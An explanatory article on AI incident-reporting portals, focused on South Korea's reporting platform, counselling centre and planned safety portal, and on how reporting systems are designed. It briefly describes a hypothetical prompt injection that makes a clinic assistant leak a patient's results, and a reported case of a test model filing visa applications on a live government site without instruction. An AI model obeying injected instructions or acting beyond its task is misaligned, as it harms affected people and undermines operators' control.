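# AI safety portals and incident reporting: how a report of harm can lead to a warning, an answer or a remedy

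## What an AI safety portal is and what it connects

An AI safety portal is a public website, usually a government's, where people can learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), report harm from an AI system, or find the body that can help them. Similar systems have long existed for unsafe products, medicines, cars and financial complaints, but the AI versions are new. California, the European Commission and China's internet regulator have opened reporting channels that differ in scope, and South Korea's government plans a portal.

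The harms that might reach such a site have little in common beyond the technology. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, gives some examples. A woman gave 830,000 euros to a scammer who used deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos made with AI) to pose as Brad Pitt. An Atlanta man spent ten days in jail after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. The woman needed her bank and the police, and the man needed a lawyer. Neither had an obvious reason to look for a website about AI, and one that only recorded the event would not have helped them much.

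### Incidents and hazards

The OECD also supplied the definitions from which much later work starts. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an **AI incident** as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury to people, or harm to their health;
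- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance of the same sort that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

The definitions are broad. Health includes mental health, damage to a person's reputation counts as a breach of fundamental rights, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Misuse also counts, so a scammer's deepfake can be an AI incident even if the software worked as its maker intended. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

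Sources disagree about how to classify near misses, which are events that would have caused harm if chance or somebody's action had not prevented it. Perset and Aranda's definitions for the OECD class them as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classes them as incidents, as do some of the public databases compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Anyone comparing two databases' totals first needs to check whether each one counts near misses. The OECD's classification is probably more useful for a portal, because people who were harmed tend to want different things from people who narrowly avoided harm.

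### One event, three reports

Imagine a clinic that uses an AI assistant to answer patients' emails. Someone sends the assistant a message with hidden instructions, and it replies with another patient's test results.

The patient can write a complaint to the clinic or to a privacy regulator. The clinic is the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use on or for other people). She wants to know who has her results and wants the recipient to delete them, and she may want money. Whoever reads the complaint needs her name and the dates to put something right for her.

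A security researcher who works out how to trigger the leak can send a vulnerability report to the developer, the company that built the assistant. The report gives the steps for reproducing the leak, and the developer's engineers can use it to fix the flaw without knowing the patient's name. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A vulnerability can therefore exist before anyone is harmed and remain after the clinic has paid the patient.

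The clinic, the patient or a bystander can also write an incident report, which describes the event to a regulator or a public database so that others can learn from it. An analyst compares it with other reports to try to find out whether other clinics have had the same leak and how bad it was. The report does not have to include a request on the patient's behalf.

Picking the right channel is hard even for specialists. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they accepted very different reports. Anthropic's and Google's forms covered vulnerabilities in their own systems, OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents, and several databases took reports about any company's system. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which options existed, and a patient with no technical background is unlikely to know more.

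Complaints do not automatically become incident data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how a city handles a resident's complaint about a decision it made with the help of an algorithm. The city passes the complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The city could therefore settle every complaint fairly without noticing that the same fault had caused them all.

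### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much people's needs differ.

A parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot gives a dose that is too high. If the child takes it and falls ill, this is an AI incident. If the parent checks the packet first and catches the mistake, it is a near miss, which the OECD calls a hazard. Either way, the parent probably wants the company to correct the answer and wants other parents to hear about it. If the child was hurt, the parent may also want compensation.

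A person finds a sexual deepfake of themselves on a social media platform. They have never used the tool that made it, but they are still an affected person, meaning someone whose safety, rights or interests an AI system affects. They want the image removed quickly. The uploader, the platform and the company behind the image tool all contributed to the harm, and the platform is the one that can take the image down.

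A job applicant rejected by an employer's automated system may want to know why and may want a person to review the application. Digital Today reported that at a February 2026 meeting on South Korea's plans, the activist Lee Ji-eun said applicants rejected by AI hiring systems at public institutions struggle to learn the reasons or the criteria and have no clear way to object.

Any system that takes only "incidents" will have difficulty with the applicant's case. A rejection is a harm in the OECD's sense only if it breached the applicant's rights, and the applicant cannot tell whether it did because the employer has not explained the decision. The applicant therefore has to complain before knowing whether the rejection counts as an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a series of filters. One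 of the earliest is attribution, which requires somebody to recognise the harm as a failure of AI. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email may never do so.

### The four jobs of a portal

A portal can inform people about a risk and how to respond to it. It can receive reports and refer them to the authority or company with the power to act. It can also obtain a remedy, such as removal, correction, an explanation, a review, a repair, a refund or compensation.

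Most existing channels do one or two of these. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) announced a platform that explains the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Australian Government's *Where to go for help with AI harms* directs readers to the agency for their problem and takes no reports itself. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, collects people's accounts through a form for its *AI Harms Register* (2026) but doesn't direct them to an agency. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database, a long-running public database, take submissions and publish them. The numbering on its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached 1697 by September 2026.

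China's channel also mainly receives reports. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026), the internet regulator's reporting centre accepts reports on 14 kinds of problem by telephone and through official social media accounts. These include unregistered models, AI-made content without the required label, false information, and harm to minors. Most are breaches of rules that any member of the public might spot, even if the breach didn't harm them.

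The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets anyone willing to give their name allege a breach of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office issues a reference number and, if the complainant consents, may refer the complaint to a national authority. The tool covers only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The tool would often cover the parent's chatbot, but often not hiring software from a specialist vendor.

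Even a complaint within scope may do little for the parent. The parent would have to allege that the wrong dose broke the AI Act, which is different from showing that it was dangerous. Under the European Union's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), the authorities that police products on the market take complaints into account in their supervision. The article leaves other legal remedies open but provides none of its own.

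Singapore comes closest to covering all four jobs, though only for online harm. The Ministry of Law's *You need not face online harm alone* connects victims with counselling, the platforms' own reporting tools, a public Online Safety Commission, and information on legal action. These services suit the person in the deepfake well but offer little to the rejected applicant.

The gap between reports and remedies is partly deliberate. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare reports. They intentionally leave out guidance on what to do after an incident. That limit is reasonable for a data standard, but a government that only adopts the standard will have a well-organised record of harms and no way to remedy them.

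### Two flows of information

Governments learn about AI failures from developers, who notify officials of serious events, and from members of the public, who report what happened to them. Governments have recently put a lot of work into reporting by developers.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an American example. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. The department processed none of them. Within days a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. These practices cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks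 by itself) takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

So officials want to hear about a stray visa form that hurt no one, with good reason, because it may be an early sign of something worse. But this system makes no provision for the parent, the person in the deepfake or the applicant.

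California shows the mismatch most clearly because it handles both flows through one website. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) invites both developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its internal parameters, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. None of the three invented cases meets this definition.

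The mismatch goes beyond the threshold. Under the law's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report must state why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An outsider, unlike the developer, usually has to guess about internal use. The office "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The section does not require the office to reply to the person who sent the report.

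These choices make sense for a system meant to warn officials of disaster while protecting trade secrets and security. Wei and Heim give a more general reason why one channel rarely serves both flows well. Reporting can aim at learning, which works best when companies speak candidly, or at accountability through corrective action or penalties. Companies will report less if they expect to be fined for what they disclose, yet complainants often want the finding of fault that companies fear. Wei and Heim conclude that governments may need separate systems for the two aims. Somebody then has to make sure that information moves between them.

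Channels for company insiders are a separate type, though their names can be misleading. New York's portal for unsafe AI is for AI workers who want to report unsafe conduct confidentially, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026). The EU has a similar tool where insiders can stay anonymous, unlike consumers who use the EU's complaints tool.

Developers' reports probably don't make reports from the public unnecessary. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms, especially those whose effects are spread thinly over many people, may be invisible to both developer and deployer, so detection depends entirely on the people affected. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study counted faults in running services, not harm to the public, so the figure shows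 only that automated monitoring leaves large gaps.

The existing public collections do not fill those gaps either. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a database built from news articles, with a process for public submissions still in development. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged in *Message Incoming* that incidents in the media are likely a small fraction of the total. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that reporting schemes in healthcare, transport, cybersecurity and AI typically rely on one or two of three sources: compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. They recommend using all three.

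### From a report to a result

For the parent's report to change anything, several organisations have to act in turn. A government decides who may report, which events count and which reports are compulsory. An office receives the report, sorts it by urgency and severity (triage), and sends it to a body with the power to act. The company answers, or an authority makes it answer. The remedy depends on the harm. A platform removes the deepfake, a person reviews the applicant's rejection, and a developer fixes the chatbot or pays for the loss. Analysts compare the report with others and look for a pattern. If they find one, somebody has to publish a warning that the next parent can read before giving the medicine.

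## A working example: South Korea's reporting platform and planned portal

South Korea is a useful example of these steps because figures exist on what happened to the public's reports. The media regulator runs a website where people can report risks in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). A separate counselling centre advises people who have already suffered harm. The government's AI Safety Institute wants to add a portal in early 2027 at the earliest.

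### The regulator's platform

English-language reports translate the regulator's Korean name, 방송미디어통신위원회, in several ways. MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025) uses "Korea Media Communications Commission" (KMCC). The regulator, previously called the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), relaunched under its new name on 1 October 2025.

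The idea for the platform came from the KCC. Shin & Kim's *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), a law firm's summary of the commission's plans for 2025, mentions a site where users could report risks from generative AI. The site opened that year as the Generative AI User Participation Platform.

The ZDNet Korea article *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'* (박, 2026) describes how the platform works. A user who finds a risk in an AI service reports it there. The KMCC reviews the report and can ask the company to improve the service. It is also supposed to use the collected cases when it makes policy on protecting users.

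So the platform mostly takes incident reports, not complaints. A parent who tells the KMCC that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of fever medicine might get the chatbot corrected, but the process has no step that gives the parent anything personally.

### From 387 reports to 53 answers

The KMCC gave its figures for January to September 2026 to Han Jun-ho, a member of the parliamentary committee that covers broadcasting and communications. They became public on 29 October.

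| January to September 2026 | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of forwarded reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 387 | 100% | |
| Not forwarded | 169 | 43.7% | |
| Forwarded to companies | 218 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Answered | 53 | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| Unanswered | 165 | 42.6% | 75.7% |

Companies answered 24.3% of the reports the KMCC sent them, which measures how responsive the companies were. The 13.7% figure is more useful to someone about to fill in the form, because it also counts the 169 reports that the KMCC never forwarded. The published figures don't show why it didn't forward them. Some may have been duplicates, too vague to act on, or still waiting for review, and each of these would need a different fix.

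The figures count reports, and the number of companies behind them is unknown, so they don't establish the claim in the headline of 박's article that three in four companies did not respond. One large company could have ignored all 165 reports, or dozens of companies could have ignored a few each, which would mean the KMCC has a problem with its whole method rather than with one company. Some of the 165 may also have reached a company only shortly before the count closed.

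The reports that overseas AI companies left unanswered included serious ones about the making of sexual deepfakes, leaks of personal information and the misuse of medicines.

The KMCC put more work into six cases, consulting experts twice during the year and then asking companies to confirm the facts and submit an improvement plan. The material Han received showed one reply. Six cases are too few to support a percentage, but they show that the regulator's extra preparation did not guarantee an answer. The unanswered cases included a violation of someone's right to control their own likeness and a case of racial bias, both of which the experts had rated as serious.

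The KMCC says its staff phone companies that have not replied and ask them to respond. Some companies said they had already dealt with the problem, but 박 found too little evidence of which features or services they had changed. The KMCC also did not clearly show that any report had affected its policies.

So nobody outside the companies knows how many reports led to a fix. The number could be well below 53, since a reply counts as an answer even if the company fixed nothing. It could also be higher, since a company can correct a chatbot without writing back. For some reports, the KMCC could find out with fairly little effort by asking the chatbot the same question several times and recording its answers. That would work for the fever medicine report but not for a leak of personal information, where the evidence is on the company's servers.

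### Why companies can ignore the requests

The KMCC *asks* companies to improve, and the only follow-up it has described is a telephone call. It has also had trouble getting material from companies under a revised law against false information online. 서 (2026), in *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출…방미통위원장 "강제수단 미비"*, reported that two months after the law took effect, only one of nine large platforms, the forum DCInside, had submitted its policy for handling reports and material on how it applied the policy. The eight that had not included Google, Meta, X, TikTok and the Korean companies Naver and Kakao. The KMCC's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, told parliament on 8 September that the legal basis for supervising the platforms was weak and that he lacked the means to compel them.

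That law covers disinformation, so it is only indirect evidence about the AI platform. But if large companies can omit material that a law requires, it is not surprising that many of them don't respond to a request about a single chatbot answer.

The KMCC can already use some existing law. According to LexBlog's summary, the KMCC's guide for AI companies treats providers of AI services as a type of telecommunications business. The Telecommunications Business Act forbids such businesses from harming users' interests in certain ways or keeping important matters from them. The act could help with a misleading subscription, for example, but it is less clear that one wrong answer about medicine would break it, and the platform exists largely for reports of that kind. A deadline for replying, like the one American financial companies face when a customer complains through the federal regulator,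 would be a narrower change than a new set of prohibitions and would bear directly on the 165.

### The reporting contest

A second set of figures comes from a contest run by the Korea Association for ICT Promotion (KAIT), an industry body, with the KMCC's support. KAIT invited the public to report problems with generative AI between 13 July and 12 October 2026. After the award ceremony, 박 (2026) wrote in *해열제 복용법 틀리고 추가 노출 권하고...생성형AI 위험제보 376건* that KAIT had received 376 reports, on subjects such as help with illegal acts, sexual offences, sexual harassment and false information. A panel of academics, lawyers and people from consumer groups selected three high-risk cases.

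One of the problems that came up closely matched the parent's case. People who asked how to give a sick child fever medicine, or how to give first aid, had received wrong information. In another case, a system produced a sexual image or video and then, without being asked, suggested showing more of the body.

The panel's advice was fairly specific:

- Chatbots should check a medicine's ingredients more carefully before answering a question about it.
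- In medical questions and emergencies they should put official guidance first.
- Companies should block features that turn a photo of a person into a sexual one.
- Companies should also verify users' ages in a way that works.

As of 3 December, KAIT was still planning to send the cases and the advice to the companies and ask for improvements. It will also share its analysis with the KMCC. Unless somebody had alerted the company separately, the people who could correct a wrong dose reported on the first day of the contest had still not heard about it more than four and a half months later. That delay is acceptable for a question about general design, but an annual contest is a poor way to handle a medicine error that another parent might run into the same evening. At the time of the ceremony, KAIT's vice-chair did warn parents directly to put advice from a specialist or the 119 emergency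 service ahead of a chatbot's.

Adding the 376 contest reports to the platform's 387 could count some twice, because the two periods overlap from 13 July to 30 September and 박 does not specify in either article whether the platform's count includes contest entries. If the entries arrived evenly over the contest's 92 days, about 327 came in by the end of September. If the platform's count includes those, the platform received only about 60 other reports in nine months. If it doesn't, the contest still drew nearly as many reports in three months as the platform did in nine. Either way, a campaign with awards seems to bring in reports much faster than a reporting form alone.

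However, many people who entered the contest were probably testing chatbots to see what would go wrong, rather than reporting harm they had suffered. Their entries are useful for finding faults, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how often those faults harm anyone.

### The counselling centre

People who have suffered harm can report it to a separate service, the Online Damage 365 Center (온라인피해365센터), which KAIT also operates. The KCC announced in December 2024 that the centre would take reports about AI. The Asia Business Daily's *If You Discover Hate or Discrimination AI Content?* describes two forms, one for harm from AI technology or from crimes connected with AI services, and one for inconvenience and dissatisfaction with a service.

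The harms and grievances the KCC expected included defamation, breaches of copyright and privacy, hateful content, sexual deepfakes and financial crime, along with billing disputes and poor quality. A person can talk to a counsellor by telephone or through the messaging app KakaoTalk before filing a report. A counsellor then checks the report, explains what to do about that type of harm, and follows up.

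The centre suits the person in the deepfake better than the platform does, because that person mainly needs someone to explain what to do next. South Korea has separate arrangements for removing sexual images, so the counsellor would mainly help by referring the person to them quickly. The parent would probably use the platform if they caught the wrong dose in time and the centre if the child fell ill, although the KCC's list didn't include physical injury. Neither service suits the rejected job applicant, because an applicant doesn't use the employer's software as a customer and the list doesn't include automated decisions.

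The KCC had considered a single relief body for telecommunications, online services and AI, which would have combined the work of several existing bodies. The Asia Business Daily's *AI User Damage Relief Organization to Be Established... Broadcasting Commission Considering Formation* reported that the commission was looking for researchers to study the idea. In December 2024, the KCC announced a more modest service that gives advice and follows up on it.

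Because the KMCC's system sends people who have actually been harmed to the centre, the platform's 387 reports are mostly of risks that users noticed. The total can't serve as an estimate of how many South Koreans AI has harmed.

### A small channel in a country that reports a lot

South Koreans readily report dangers in general. The interior ministry's Safety Sinmungo, a service for reporting everyday hazards such as a blocked storm drain, receives more than 39,000 reports a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE to Handle Over 10 Million Safety Reports Annually*. The AI platform averaged between one and two reports a day over nine months.

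A lack of users does not explain the difference. Son reported in Digital Today that 38.9% of South Koreans surveyed in 2025 had used generative AI, up from 24.0% in 2024. If that share held for the whole population of about 52 million, the country had about 20 million users, and the platform received roughly one report for every 50,000 of them.

The comparison is still loose. Safety Sinmungo accepts almost any visible hazard, such as a blocked drain, which anyone can recognise and photograph. Readers can't recognise a wrong dose in an AI's answer unless they already know better. Safety Sinmungo also passes the report to a public department that can send someone to clear the drain, while the KMCC has to ask a private company, often a foreign one, to change its product. People have less reason to report a problem when they doubt that anyone will act on the report.

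Han wants the government to make the platform better known, companies to cooperate and the public to see results. The order of these steps matters because if publicity brought the platform even 1% of Safety Sinmungo's traffic, it would receive nine months' worth of reports every day, and a follow-up system that relies on telephone calls could not keep up.

Sorting that many reports takes a lot of work. Safety Sinmungo uses keywords to classify some of them automatically, but typing errors and vague wording make this less accurate, and staff then have to look through the photos and videos and forward the reports themselves. The ministry is preparing to have an AI model from the Korean company LG do much of this, with a pilot due to start in 2026. Urgent reports, such as one about a blocked drain in the rainy season, could then skip the classification department and go straight to the people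 who respond.

### The AI Safety Institute's portal

The planned portal belongs to another part of the government, the AI Safety Institute, which works with the Ministry of Science and ICT. The institute opened in November 2024 to evaluate AI risks and research technology and policy for preventing them. 김 (2026) interviewed its head, Kim Myung-joo, for ZDNet Korea in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. So far the institute has concentrated on testing systems before people use them, including AI that the company Kakao and the National Assembly were about to adopt. Kim Myung-joo now wants it to take in reports of everyday harm as well, find the causes and prevent repeats.

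When someone reports a risk, the portal is supposed to give them the information they need or connect them to the agency responsible. Any remedy would have to come from the agency that receives the case, and the institute could not order one. Kim Myung-joo said the institute does not approve or stop products. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a system or restrict a feature.

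He wants the portal because of AI agents. An agent that misjudges a task can delete files or spend money, and the person harmed may never have used AI. A channel for users of generative AI was not designed for that person.

Finding the cause of such an accident requires logs, the records of what someone told the agent to do and what it then did. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent made a bad decision. The company that runs the agent will often hold the logs, possibly abroad. Kim Myung-joo proposed reporting and cooperation procedures so that South Korea could receive information and investigate whenever an accident abroad affects its users. He has also found that companies don't invite the institute to test their models just because it wants to. The KMCC's experience suggests that goodwill won't be enough here either. If the portal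 simply refers chatbot problems to the KMCC, they will enter a system in which three out of four forwarded reports went unanswered.

While the portal is in preparation, the ministry and the institute have recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and risks. They launched the group, called AI 안전 지킴이 (roughly "AI safety guardians"), on 12 November 2026. The institute verifies the volunteers' reports, uses them in its evaluations and research, and shares them with the companies concerned.

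Verification is a sensible addition, since a company will find it harder to dismiss a fault that a government laboratory has reproduced. Korean-speaking testers are also useful because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so foreign evaluations may miss problems that a volunteer in Seoul would find. But 80 testers will mostly find faults that show up when someone types a question, and they are unlikely to discover why an employer's software rejected someone else's job application.

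### An unfinished plan

The portal is one item in a national master plan for AI safety, which the science ministry has been drafting with academics and industry. Digital Today reported in February 2026 that the draft also included plans to develop AI safety agents and to link the relevant agencies so that they could provide information on preventing and responding to risks. Kim Myung-joo presented plans for at least three research centres with universities and for training more than 150 specialists.

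The ministry said then that it would announce details in the first half of the year. On 30 September it was still setting up a working group of officials and outside experts to prepare the plan, and the group was due to start work in October, according to Edaily's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026). The portal could therefore open before the government has decided how the agencies behind it will share the work.

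Money for safety is also limited. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), a budget report in the Electronic Times, put AI safety and trust at 27.4 billion won in the ministry's proposed 2027 budget, which is 0.3% of the total and 36% more than in 2026. The ministry wants to spend 6.1 trillion won on models, computing and data. The safety money has to cover testing, ethical assessments and work against deepfakes, among other things, and the reported figures don't list a separate amount for the portal.

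### The objection that a portal is not a remedy

Lee Ji-eun, the activist who raised the case of rejected job applicants, criticised the plan at the ministry's consultation on 6 February 2026. She works for 참여연대, a civic group known in English as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. She argued that people at risk need a way to resolve their problem and get help, and that large-scale plans such as portals and training programmes left this out. She said the government should also create a relief system that the public can easily use.

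South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes the concept of an "affected person", but Lee said that it does not sufficiently spell out which harms such a person might suffer, what rights they have or how they can obtain a remedy. If she is right, a portal may direct an affected person to an agency that has nothing to enforce.

Lee's objection is strongest for automated decisions. The rejected applicant lacks a clear right to an explanation and a review, and referral can't create one. Victims of deepfakes, fraud and privacy breaches can often rely on laws that existed before generative AI, and many of them mainly need to know where to go. A well-made portal could help them even if parliament passed no new laws. The objection is therefore compatible with building the portal, provided the government doesn't treat the portal as the relief system.

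The ministry replied that it would reflect the views from the meeting in the master plan. The plan is still unfinished, so it is hard to call that an answer. Kim Myung-joo was closer to Lee's position in November, when he said a system that can respond immediately to people's harm was an urgent priority. But a portal that informs people and refers them elsewhere would still leave others to provide the relief.

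The KMCC came closest to a substantive response, although it did not present it as one. In September 2026 one of its commissioners, Ryu Shin-hwan, announced plans for a law to protect users of AI services. The Electronic Times' *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진…이용거부권·설명요구권 보장* (2026) reports that the law would include a right to refuse AI and a right to demand an explanation. ZDNet Korea's *방미통위, 'AI 이용자 보호법' 만든다* (2026) adds that the KMCC would leave industry to regulate itself except where AI could violate basic rights or harm users. The KCC had already promised a user protection law twenty months earlier, in January 2025.

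The applicant lacks a right to an explanation, and the proposed law might not give them one. It would apply to AI services that companies provide over communications networks, and it refers to *users*, which for a hiring system arguably means the employer. Unless the drafters extend the right to the people an AI system makes decisions about, the applicant could read about it on the new portal but be unable to claim it.

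## Deciding who reports, what counts and what is compulsory

South Korea's platform takes reports from any user but doesn't require companies to act on them. By contrast, the main AI reporting laws in Europe and the United States require certain companies to report serious events and mostly leave the public to use other channels. An American state government may therefore hear from a developer within a day of a disaster but never learn that a chatbot gave someone the wrong dose of fever medicine. Legislators settle most of what gets reported when they write the definitions. If those definitions give nobody a reason to report an incident, careful work later can't recover the missing report.

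### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- the policy goal, which is either learning how to prevent incidents or holding someone accountable for harm;
- who sends the reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, security or rights;
- how far a risk must have materialised before it belongs in the system;
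- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or entirely unknown to the receiver;
- what the receiver does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

To illustrate the fourth choice, suppose a chatbot tends to confuse two strengths of a children's medicine. Wei and Heim would call that tendency a hazard, using the word more narrowly than the OECD does. Once parents can ask the chatbot about doses, the hazard becomes a "situation" because people are exposed to it. A wrong dose that a parent catches by checking the packet is a near miss, and one that makes a child ill is a harm event. If a reporting system accepts only harm events, its operators can't learn anything from the first three stages.

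Some of the choices conflict. Anonymity protects an employee who fears retaliation, but the receiver can't ask the employee follow-up questions, and nobody can obtain a remedy for a person they can't identify. Someone who wants a deepfake removed has little use for full anonymity but needs confidentiality, which keeps their name from the public.

The rejected job applicant is most affected by which types of incident a reporting system accepts. Discrimination by an employer's software falls outside both safety measures, which protect people from an AI system, and security measures, which protect the system from people. Wei and Heim found that most of the reporting systems they reviewed don't accept both safety and rights incidents. They suggest this is because people, rather than machines, used to commit most rights violations. A government that copies its form from aviation could easily leave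 applicants no way to report an unfair rejection.

### What older industries found

Wei and Heim drew on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases. AI has mostly had only independent databases. Their top contributors tend to come from civil society, and the databases often lack the information an engineer would need to prevent a similar incident.

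In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those reports, including all the near misses. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow a similar ratio. If they do, parents who noticed the mistake in time hold most of the evidence about wrong doses.

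Extra channels also bring in events that the main one misses. By one estimate, American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. Pesticide reporting relies on an even wider group, including farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, because the harm often appears far from the manufacturer. The same is probably true of AI harm. In the fever medicine case, the parent saw the answer, a doctor saw the child, and the developer has the logs.

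Another question is who should receive the reports. Advocates of voluntary reporting usually point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the space agency NASA run the system because the FAA itself regulates airlines and NASA does not. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

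The American railways copied the design, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. So a neutral receiver and confidentiality aren't enough if the industry doesn't want to take part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, for several reasons. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. And a very friendly relationship between regulator and developers might lead the regulator to serve the developers' interests. It seems safer to me to plan for developers to behave like rail companies.

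### The case for combining three kinds of report

Dixon and Frase recommend using compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports together because each has weaknesses on its own. Their paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines compulsory reporting as a duty on organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report, often under set guidelines. Citizen reporting is similar to voluntary reporting, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

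Mandatory reporting is useful because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from device manufacturers who have to send them. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average.

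Compulsory duties usually cover only severe harm, so near misses and small recurring faults need a voluntary route. But CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Reports from citizens can cover harms that a company never notices or doesn't recognise as harm.

Those citizens may be more likely to complain to a company than to a government website. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If users of AI behave similarly, most of the public's evidence goes into companies' own complaint forms. Requiring companies to pass on what users tell them could then reveal more than a portal would. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go part of the way, requiring providers to open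 channels where users can report problems, and to report illegal content to the government.

### Candour, haste and overload

The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that it makes companies less candid. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere could use these details to prevent a repeat, but a lawyer suing the company could also use them as evidence. Wei and Heim add that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opposing lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

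This is a good argument against punishing companies for what they disclose, but a much weaker one against punishing silence, since a company that risks a fine only by staying silent has a reason to speak. Protecting disclosures is harder to reconcile with the interests of the affected person, who may need the company's own account to prove a claim. A law could protect the written report and still let courts see the logs and emails behind it. That would preserve some candour and still give the injured child's parents some evidence, although lawyers would surely dispute which documents the protection covers.

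The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, warned in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Reporting in stages mostly addresses this concern, since the company sends a short notice soon after it discovers the event and adds its findings later. The Forum also warned that a reporting duty can't replace the ability to respond, which is harder to address. South Korea's unanswered reports are an example of this problem.

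People who would have to read the reports worry about overload. If the threshold for reporting is too low, useful reports get lost among trivial ones, and ordinary product complaints can swamp the safety reports. Overlapping rules add to the volume. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other. But for AI channels open to the public, getting too few reports seems to be the more pressing problem, at least judging by the Korean figures.

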